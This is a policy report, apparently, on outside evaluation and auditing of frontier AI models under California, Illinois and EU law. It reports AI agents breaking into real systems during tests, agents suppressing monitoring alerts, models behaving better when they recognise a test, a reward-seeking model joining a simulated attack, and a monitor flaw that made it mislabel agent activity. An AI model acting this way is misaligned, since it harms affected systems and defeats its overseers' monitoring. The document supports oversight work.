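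Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the case relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, a general law about business conduct. Bonta wants a court to order better monitoring and secure test environments, and to impose penalties of $2,500 per violation. He has spoken of 80 known incidents, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). If the court counted each incident as one violation, the penalties would total only $200,000, but it could count violations in other ways that lead to a much larger sum. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he calls risky, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

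OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. That objection is partly fair, because models from Anthropic, Google and Meta also broke into real systems during tests. But it does not address the claim that OpenAI's own precautions were inadequate. The court has not yet ruled on that claim.

A lawsuit can uncover more than a voluntary evaluation, because a court can order a company to hand over documents. But it comes too late for anyone the models have already harmed, and it may make other developers think it is safer to publish less. Bonta's complaint, for example, cites OpenAI's own report that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts. A legal duty to be audited would reduce this problem, because a company could not avoid the audit by keeping quiet.

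### Federal law and the states

Congress could override the states. According to *Attorney General Bonta Warns AI Companies*, from the California Attorney General's Office, Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws in 2025. Bonta opposed the ban, and it failed that July. Such a ban would have prevented Illinois from enforcing its audit requirement until about 2035.

A federal law could also go further than the states have. DLA Piper describes a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that would require large developers to hire auditors licensed by the federal government. This would combine Illinois's audit requirement with the kind of official approval that California is preparing. Virginia has told its officials to study a similar system.

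The Illinois Act allows a state agency to recognise a federal rule as equivalent. A developer that followed the recognised rule would count as complying with the Act, and would violate the Act if it broke that rule. To qualify, the federal rule must require independent audits that are substantially equivalent to those in Illinois or stricter. The White House Accord would probably not qualify, because it is voluntary.

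## The European Union: outside evaluation under the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act probably comes closer than any American law to requiring outside tests before release. The Act requires companies with very capable models to evaluate them, but the duty to use outside experts comes from a voluntary code of practice, which most of the leading Western developers have signed. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, left out the code when she told Portuguese journalists in November 2026 that the Act obliges these companies to have external experts test their models, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

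### Which models pose systemic risk

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". Such risk comes from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and could significantly affect the European market, public health, safety or fundamental rights. In practice, the test is how much computation was used to train the model. *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the threshold as 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure in Illinois, and estimates that 5 to 15 companies worldwide have such models.

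Their developers, which the Act calls providers, must evaluate the models with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, and must conduct and document adversarial testing (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*). They must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack. Publishing a model's weights does not exempt its developer, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, with a transition period for models already on sale.

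The clause on evaluation does not mention outside evaluators, so a company whose own staff tested Alder thoroughly and documented the work could argue that it had fully met that clause.

### What the Code adds

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires companies that sign it to complete a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market. The assessment always covers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The company's own staff test the model for each risk, and independent external evaluators must also test it unless one of two exceptions applies.

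An evaluator is independent if it does not depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management, and if the company does not control the evaluator's conclusions. The evaluator also needs relevant expertise and adequate information security, and must agree to protect any trade secrets it sees. The company picks the evaluator and explains its choice to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. No public body approves evaluators in advance.

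The Code is unusually specific about access. Where appropriate, evaluators should get the model's chain of thought, its internal activity, relevant training data and the version with the fewest safeguards. They must also have enough time, for example at least 20 business days for most risks and methods.

The Code's example of 20 working days amounts to four weeks. Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra in 2026, although OpenAI had signed the Code. The AI Office would have good reason to ask OpenAI why it thought three days were enough for tests of deceptive behaviour, though this does not prove a breach, because the 20 days are only an example and other outsiders tested Astra too.

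Signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model after release, including to a version with few safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. They may delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days only in unusual cases, such as when publishing it would materially increase the risk. By contrast, OpenAI's sample contract of November 2025 required evaluators to get written approval before publishing.

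### When a signatory can skip the outside test

A company may release a model without outside evaluation of a particular risk in two situations.

1. The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The company must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model's scores on lightweight benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible or harmless differences. And the company must know of no other difference, for example in safeguards or behaviour, that could reasonably be expected to increase the risk materially.
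2. The company cannot find a qualified evaluator, despite searching early (for example, through a public call open for 20 business days) and promptly notifying the evaluators it identified. It must then take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Suppose outside evaluators tested a model called Alder before its release, and its developer now wants to sell a cheaper version, Alder Swift. On a cyber benchmark, Alder scored 60% and Swift scored 57%. Swift has the same safeguards and no new tools, so the developer can skip the outside cyber test if it justifies this in its report to the AI Office. But on a biology benchmark, Alder scored 48% and Swift scored 55%. That rise is too large to dismiss, so the developer needs an outside biology test.

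The developer keeps a public call open for 20 business days, but the only two qualified applicants are busy until autumn. The second exception now applies, so the developer can release Swift after its own staff have tested the biology risk, provided it still judges that risk acceptable after allowing for the lack of an outside evaluation.

The first exception is sensible in principle, because qualified evaluators are scarce and should not spend weeks retesting weaker models. But its conditions leave some gaps. A model that was on sale before the Code appeared in July 2025 can serve as a reference even if no outsider tested it, as long as the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. This gap will matter less as those models fall further behind the frontier.

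It is also unclear whether a model that skipped the outside test can become the reference for the next one. If it can, and each of ten versions scored one point higher than the last, the tenth would be ten points above the only model outsiders had tested.

Benchmarks are also a poor guide to deception. Swift could score lower than Alder on every test of ability and still be more likely to mislead its users. The developer would have to take that tendency into account if it knew about it, but it might not find out without a scheming test.

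Whether a developer can use the second exception depends partly on the terms it offers evaluators. An evaluator that refuses to protect confidential information does not count as qualified, so a developer that demanded very broad secrecy might find no qualified evaluator. The AI Office would see the developer's justification and could challenge it, but probably only after the release.

### Who signed, and what the others must do

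*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it made the same promises about outside evaluation as OpenAI but has to show in other ways that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

Meta refused to sign, objecting that the Code would hold back innovation. It said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the Commission's list of signatories either.

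A company that has not signed must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses (*Article 55*). Meta could point to outside tests, such as Apollo's work on Muse Spark, or argue that its internal tests were good enough. The Commission has not said publicly what it would accept.

Signing the Code makes a company's position more predictable, because the European Commission says it will focus on whether signatories keep to it. But the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The Commission probably could not fine a signatory for breaking a promise in the Code without showing that the company had also failed to meet the Act's own requirements.

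### The Commission's powers since August 2026

For the first year, companies had duties but the Commission could not enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has had four main powers over general-purpose models:

- **Requests for information.** The Commission can demand technical documents and anything else it needs to check compliance.
- **Its own evaluations.** It can test a model if the documents are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from its scientific panel of 60 experts. It can appoint independent experts to do the work and request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code (European Commission's *Article 92*). Draft procedural rules also covered model weights and hosting infrastructure, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*.
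- **Corrective measures.** It can ask a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- **Fines.** The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*).

If Alder's developer had a turnover of €20 billion, it could be fined up to €600 million. The €15 million figure is the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. Illinois can impose at most $1 million for a first violation, so the European penalties are far more likely to influence a large developer.

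The power to appoint experts also removes a conflict of interest that affects most outside testing, since the Commission would choose the evaluator rather than the developer doing so. But this happens only when the Commission decides to open an evaluation, not routinely for every model.

### What the Commission has used so far

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies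 that had not published summaries of their training data. Arab48 reports that Chinese companies also received requests.

On 11 September, after the break-ins by AI agents during tests, a Commission spokesman said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

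The companies answered the August safety questions, and on 6 November the Commission sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe, which models were responsible and how the companies had changed their practices, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

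Virkkunen said companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and still lacked complete information. She thought companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing. The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after they learn that their model was involved, so a company that does not monitor its tests closely can report long after the breach without missing the deadline.

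The Commission does not appear to have announced any evaluation of its own, restriction or fine by early December. Virkkunen described requests for information as the usual first step. In November, an open letter from campaigners and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, urged European leaders to use the stronger powers as well. Uuk reports that the letter also called for more capacity to verify companies' claims about their computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations.

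### Does Europe have a compulsory audit before release?

It has a compulsory evaluation, and a promise of outside testing from the companies that signed.

| | Signed the safety chapter | Did not sign |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation by the company | Required by the Act | Required by the Act |
| Outside evaluation before release | Promised, with two exceptions | Not expressly required; the company must show other adequate means |
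| Who picks the evaluator | The company | The company, if it uses one |
| Report to the AI Office | By launch, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report first | No fixed report under the Code; the Commission can demand documents |
| Official approval before release | None | None |

The first draft of the Code would have given officials a larger role. It called for independent testing before deployment by parties "such as" the AI Office and suitable outside evaluators, The Decoder reported. The final text leaves the choice of evaluator to the company.

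A signatory must hold back a model if it finds the risk unacceptable, but the signatory sets the criteria and makes the decision. It must tell the AI Office whether and how the outside evaluators influenced that decision. If the evaluators had advised against releasing Alder, the developer could overrule them and explain why. The AI Office would get that explanation by the launch or soon after, though the detailed test results and any reports from the evaluators could arrive up to 15 business days later. The AI Office could then ask for Alder's withdrawal, but that would come too late if the developer had published the weights.

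Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, writes that the Commission can evaluate models before release. However, developers do not have to wait for this evaluation. How far the Act applies before release is also disputed. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, citing Euronews, says that the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Experts therefore doubt that it covers the summer's break-ins, while a Commission official argued that it can apply when a model escapes from a test and affects the European market.

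Internal use may be easier for the Commission to regulate. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model can count as placed on the market once its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. An exemption for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk. On that reading, the duties could apply to a powerful model that only the developer's staff use.

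The outside evaluators test the model, whereas the auditors that Illinois will require check whether a company followed its own safety framework. Under the Code, the company reviews its own compliance with its framework at least once a year. It must also assign someone to give its board assurance that its risk management works. But the company decides whether to do this work in-house or hire an outside firm (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*).

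Developers also keep a lot of control over what counts as a good result. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that they decide what "safe" means and when to stop testing, without having to disclose these as decisions. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. This would make companies easier to compare, but the AI Office still wouldn't know whether their answers were true. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies, which could help the Office check those answers.

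### Conformity assessment is a different procedure

These rules are separate from the Act's conformity assessment, though people often confuse the two. Conformity assessment is compulsory before sale and applies to "high-risk" AI systems, a category defined by what a system is for. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists uses such as recruitment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement, for which the requirements will apply from 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts, they will apply from 2 August 2028. The European Union postponed the requirements to these dates in July 2026, but the duties for models with systemic risk already apply.

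In a conformity assessment, the provider must establish that its system meets the Act's requirements before selling it. For most of the listed uses, the provider does this itself. Some products need a check by a "notified body", an independent organisation that a national authority has approved for this work. Europe therefore has a system for approving assessors of some medical devices, but not evaluators of frontier models.

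If a company builds a recruitment tool on Alder, it will have to assess whether the tool meets the requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data quality and human oversight. The tool could pass even if Alder were dangerously good at hacking, because the assessment concerns the tool's use in recruitment. Alder's developer would still have to evaluate the model under the separate rules on systemic risk.

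## What the cases share, where they differ and what none of them covers

No outside evaluator in these cases could stop a release. Developers decided who tested their unreleased models, since even the government institutes see only models that developers agree to show them. The cases differ more in how much time the evaluators had, how much they saw and who could remove material from their reports. In the table, "unclear" marks details that do not appear to be public.

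| Case | Who chose the evaluator | Who paid | Stage | Time | Deepest access | Who could redact | What the public gets | Who could stop release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | METR's donors | Before release | Unclear | Version without guard rails; unedited chain of thought | OpenAI, which had to approve the report | METR's report | OpenAI |
| Apollo Research on GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Unclear; OpenAI offers payment | Before release | 3 days | Chain of thought, on 2 days | OpenAI, in its system card | Summary in the system card | OpenAI |
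| UK AISI on GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, by agreement | British taxpayers | Before release | Unclear | Version with cyber classifiers off | Unclear | AISI's findings, 25 days after release | OpenAI |
| Irregular's cyber tests | Developers | Developers | Before release in some cases | Usually 48–72 hours | Versions with reduced safeguards | Unclear for most clients | Some reports | Developer |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Four companies that opted in | METR's donors | Internal use | 4 weeks | Best internal models; chains of thought | Each company, for its own non-public facts | METR's report | Each company |
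| METR on research speed at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | Internal research | 11 weeks | Interviews, computing records, scores of unreleased models | Anthropic, for anything non-public | Report without most of the best evidence | Anthropic |
| METR inside Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | Whole company | Since October; no announced end | Similar to Anthropic's own risk team | Anthropic, in narrow categories | Whatever METR publishes; no approval needed | Anthropic |
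| Four pilots inside OpenAI | OpenAI | Not OpenAI for METR or Transluce; otherwise unclear | Training, internal use and OpenAI's own tests | 6 weeks (Transluce) to 4 months (Apollo) | Checkpoints, training data, monitoring records | OpenAI | Reports still to come | OpenAI |
| Google's testers of Gemini 3 Pro | Google | Unclear; Google offers payment | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Scope, with little detail | Google |
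| CAISSI, the US federal tester | Developers, by agreement | US taxpayers | Before and after release | At most 30 days under the June order | Versions with few or no safeguards | The government | No assessments since June 2026 | Developer, though officials once used export controls |
| White House Accord auditor | Company | Company | Internal controls | Not set | Not set | Not set | Nothing required | Company |
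| Illinois audit, from 2028 | Developer | Developer | Every year | No minimum | All records reasonably necessary, including trade secrets | Developer, on listed grounds | Summary and redacted report | Developer; the state can only sue |
| EU Code of Practice | Developer | Not set | Before release | For example, 20 business days | Least-safeguarded version, internals, training data | Unclear | Report goes to the AI Office | Developer; the Commission can order withdrawal |

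In the cases where the time is known, evaluators working just before a launch had days, and the only ones who had months were studying the company. SecureBio, which tests models' biology skills, agreed to five business days with GPT-6 Astra but got four, so it narrowed its assessment, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

### Placing the cases on the assurance levels

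Most of these cases were not audits against a standard, so their placement on the scale proposed by Brundage and colleagues is approximate and based on time and access.

| Placement | Case | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below AAL-1 | Apollo on Astra; Irregular's tests | They had days, and AAL-1 takes weeks |
| AAL-1 | METR's Frontier Risk Report | It had a month, internal models and company answers |
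| AAL-1, doubtful | METR on Sol; UK AISI on Astra | The access was sufficient, but the time is unclear |
| AAL-1, doubtful | METR on research speed at Anthropic | The time and interviews suit AAL-2, but the main data came from Anthropic |
| AAL-1, if companies follow it | EU Code of Practice | Its example of 20 business days is four weeks |
| Possibly AAL-2, doubtful | METR inside Anthropic | The access fits, but the work was seven weeks old on 4 December |
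| AAL-1, possibly AAL-2 for Apollo, doubtful | Pilots inside OpenAI | Apollo has four months, but can speak freely only to approved staff |
| Possibly AAL-2, doubtful | Illinois audit | The law opens the records but sets no minimum time |
| Cannot be placed | Google's testers; CAISSI; Accord auditors | Too little is public or settled |

None of them comes near AAL-3, which takes several years.

### Do companies act on the findings?

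A company can still act on a finding when nobody can force it to. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a Harvard Belfer Center study of 18 November 2026, looked for public signs that companies do this. It identified 1,120 separate findings in 449 reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. It classed 211 of the findings as adverse, meaning that each concerned an identifiable model or developer and might be a credible hazard under the developers' own safety policies. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk.

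The researchers counted a response only if the company had publicly documented a specific and proportionate fix, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and explicitly linked it to the finding. They found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings (86%). Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

Public evidence shows that companies responded to 25 of the 179 findings, or 14%. The true share could be much higher, because a company may fix a fault quietly or announce the fix without mentioning who found the problem. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the other 154, the share would be 57%.

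A documented response doesn't prove that the fault is gone. UK AISI, for example, could not check OpenAI's fix for the jailbreak it had found in GPT-5.5. The study also leaves out unpublished findings, including any that CAISSI has withheld since June. Even so, customers have no better evidence than the researchers had, so they usually cannot tell whether a company has fixed a fault they have read about.

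### What an evaluator stands to lose

*FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, divides evaluation into in-house work, work the developer contracts out, and independent work. Irregular's tests are contracted work. METR is harder to classify, because it takes no fee but can test an unreleased model only if the developer invites it.

Irregular has a conflict of interest because its customers include the companies whose models it tests. OpenAI and Google also offer to pay their testers. METR accepts free computing but no money from the companies it assesses, and it refuses donations made by frontier developers' employees or at their direction. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that the free computing and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies".

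An auditor's other business with a developer can create a stronger conflict of interest. Accenture, which is to place evaluators inside Anthropic, also promotes Anthropic's tools to other companies. NPR found that the two companies' press releases did not address this. Accenture could lose other income if its evaluators embarrass Anthropic, however scrupulous they are.

People also move between auditors and AI companies. Mikita Balesni left Apollo for OpenAI, and a member of METR's team received a job offer from Anthropic. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with company employees. Some of this is hard to avoid in a field of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and AI evaluation, told NPR that experts' careers will probably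 have crossed.

GovAI suggests a waiting period before evaluators join a company they have assessed or one of its competitors. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have examined. A waiting period for AI evaluators would reduce the temptation to please a future employer but also make evaluators harder to recruit.

The evaluators' own policies rely mostly on disclosure. METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and report the rest, and it weighs a person's skills against their possible bias when it assigns staff. SecureBio reported its shortened test under AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for working conditions. Readers can take a disclosed conflict into account, but disclosure doesn't change the evaluator's incentives.

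METR's largest incentive is probably access to the next model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that independent evaluation depends on the goodwill of a few companies. Open-weight models are an exception. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek and Qwen models as having no company involvement.

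### The comparison with financial auditing

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, use Enron as a warning. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor and consultant, ignored signs of fraud because it did not want to upset a valuable client. They add that, in studies of financial auditing, such incentives systematically bias findings in management's favour. Accenture's position is the closest parallel to Andersen's. Registered audit firms in the United States must describe in writing any relationship that might affect their independence, both before accepting a client and every year afterwards. For AI evaluators, such disclosures are mostly voluntary.

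The comparison with Andersen works less well for METR. Andersen wanted to keep a client's money, while METR takes no money from the companies whose models it evaluates. An American company that sells shares to the public needs an auditor's report, so some accounting firm will always have the work, but OpenAI can release a model without any report from METR.

Accountants can also check a company's books against detailed rules. METR had no comparable rules for judging how fast Anthropic was improving its models, and its team disagreed about the answer. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, whereas a bank balance doesn't change when an auditor checks it. Rules borrowed from finance could therefore make evaluators more independent without making their measurements more accurate.

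### The AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions for credible work inside a company. It came out on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei and Altman promised to let evaluators into their companies. More than 100 people signed the open letter, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. The table compares the five conditions with METR's October agreement at Anthropic and OpenAI's four November pilots.

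| Condition | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The developer doesn't own or govern the evaluator, has no other significant business with it and never ties payment to findings. The evaluator keeps editorial control and discloses conflicts. | METR appears to meet it. Accenture's other business with Anthropic conflicts with it. | METR and Transluce largely meet it. Payment is unclear for Apollo and Goodfire, and Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. |
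| 2. Several expert organisations cover different risks and can say where they disagree with each other or with staff. | Partly met. SecureBio and Accenture's Faculty also work with Anthropic, but METR has the deepest access. | Largely met. Four organisations study different questions. |
| 3. Evaluators disclose their methods, access and terms, and can speak directly to the board. They publish after a time-limited redaction process on narrow grounds. | Largely met on publication. A direct route to the board is unclear. | Partly met. Transluce can go to the board's safety committee, but OpenAI can request cuts to any non-public information. |
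| 4. The company cannot retaliate over unwelcome findings, and the evaluator's funding would survive them. | Partly met. Donors fund METR, but it is unclear what protects its access. | Unclear. Transluce can take some disputes to the safety committee. |
| 5. Access matches that of senior employees who do similar work, and includes candid one-to-one talks with staff. | Largely met. | Not met. OpenAI limits contact with staff, and Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". |

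Anthropic does better on access and publication, while OpenAI has brought in a wider range of evaluators. The letter's conditions would not have settled the dispute over Anthropic's redactions, because they permit cuts that protect "critical interests in intellectual property", and Anthropic could have claimed that protection for much of what it removed from METR's study. The letter does not name anyone to decide which interests are critical.

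Evaluators also have an interest in these terms. The Forum's chair works for Transluce, and several signatories work for organisations that would benefit from better access. The conditions are sensible, but a regulator would also want to hear from the companies and from people neither side pays.

### Access, evidence and real use

A company could meet all five conditions and the evaluation could still establish very little. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) distinguishes access from evidence and discusses how to make the results of the new access useful. An evaluator needs a question they can answer with the available material and a method that someone else could repeat.

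In METR's first work inside Anthropic, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. According to GovAI, one of the flaws METR reported was that changing a single setting made the system mislabel an agent's activity, so the monitor was much less likely to check it. Anthropic could confirm this itself by changing the setting back and forth. METR said the flaw would have been "highly non-obvious" to someone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure, so inside access was essential in this case.

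More access can also produce more material than anyone can read. Suppose the developer of Alder, the invented model from earlier sections, gives an evaluator the logs of a million tasks, and the developer's monitor failed on one task in every 1,000. If the evaluator checks 200 logs at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is about 18%. To raise that chance to 95%, the evaluator would have to check about 3,000 logs.

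Evaluators also doubt how well test results predict behaviour in real use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR it was "very difficult" to make sure that tests reveal much beyond the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that each step from a model to a larger system, and then to several agents working together, adds sources of variation. In an example from GovAI, Anthropic's automated tests found no severe misalignment in "Hacker-Opus", a model that seeks reward, yet the model showed a strong tendency to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

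Kalkar and colleagues would limit each finding to the version, tools, users and purpose that the evaluator examined, and require a new review after an update. A clean result for Alder as an email assistant would not cover its use in screening job applicants. A general certificate would overstate what was tested, but these narrower findings require many more evaluations.

Mallen still thinks there is fairly strong evidence that today's models do not cheat on tasks to serve a long-term goal beyond the task. That is reassuring about one serious danger, but a model can do considerable harm while pursuing only its current task, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

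### The gaps and the cost of closing them

Some developers, including DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, have disclosed no outside testing before release. The FRONTIER Act would make assessment compulsory for large frontier developers. Kalkar and colleagues report that organisations licensed through the US Commerce Department would assess each developer every six months. At Brundage and colleagues' estimated price for an AAL-1 audit, that would cost a developer roughly $0.6–1.2 million a year. Enforcing an American law against a foreign company that publishes its weights online would be a bigger problem than the cost.

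Training and internal use get little regular outside scrutiny except at Anthropic and OpenAI. GovAI proposes a continuous presence inside each developer, like the two or more resident inspectors that the American nuclear regulator keeps at every plant. This would take a lot of skilled people's time. Evaluators might have to move staff off pre-release tests, and developers would have to supervise the visitors and explain their systems. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* quotes Anthropic as saying that working with METR had required "significant science and engineering support".

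There is no agreed standard for a good evaluation or a passing result. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, presents guidance from an international network of government institutes, but it covers only tests that score answers without direct human judgement. OpenAI published its own recommendations in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). AEF-1 deals with the conditions under which evaluators work. Koivula and Tlaie want standards for methods and for how much evidence is enough, followed by formal accreditation of assessors.

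Writing such standards would take time, and one adopted too early could lock in weak tests. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect companies more than people. This is a practical concern under California's new law, because a company sued over harm could offer an audit to a recognised standard as evidence. Companies' own policies are a poor substitute for an outside standard. The Future of Life Institute found that they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, which leaves an auditor with no set limit to check the company against.

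There are also too few qualified evaluators for all this work. Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading developer pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. They estimated each developer's contribution at about $10–50 million, enough for 10 to 50 AAL-2 audits if each audit costs $1 million. Developers would no longer pay their assessors directly, but they could still refuse them access unless a law required it. Even with this funding, new evaluators would need years to gain experience.

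Outsiders often cannot check the results. After the break-ins during tests, Holz wrote in *Science* (*Who checks what AI can do?*) that nobody outside the labs could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened. *Audit Cards* (2025) identifies a lack of reporting standards as one barrier to transparency. GovAI recommends detailed public reports at least every quarter, with narrow redaction rights and a note wherever a redaction affects a conclusion. Such reports would increase the risk of leaks and the time spent arguing over each passage, and some companies may decline to take part while the work is voluntary. A confidential second review of the unredacted report would also help, but it would roughly double the number of outsiders who know the company's secrets.

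Finally, when an audit finds a problem, usually no one is required to act on it. According to an opinion piece in Fortune (2026), independent verification could let insurers price the risk, so a developer with poor results might pay more for insurance. Koivula and Tlaie agree this is possible but think it would need strong liability laws, and global risks are harder to insure than car accidents. A regulator that could block a release, as the House of Commons committee proposes, would have a more direct effect, but it would cause some delays and might make developers less open.

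The Belfer Center recommends formal procedures for response, repair, verification and follow-up, like those in other regulated industries. A modest version would require a developer to answer each serious finding publicly before release and let the evaluator retest the fix. This might delay the release by a few days.
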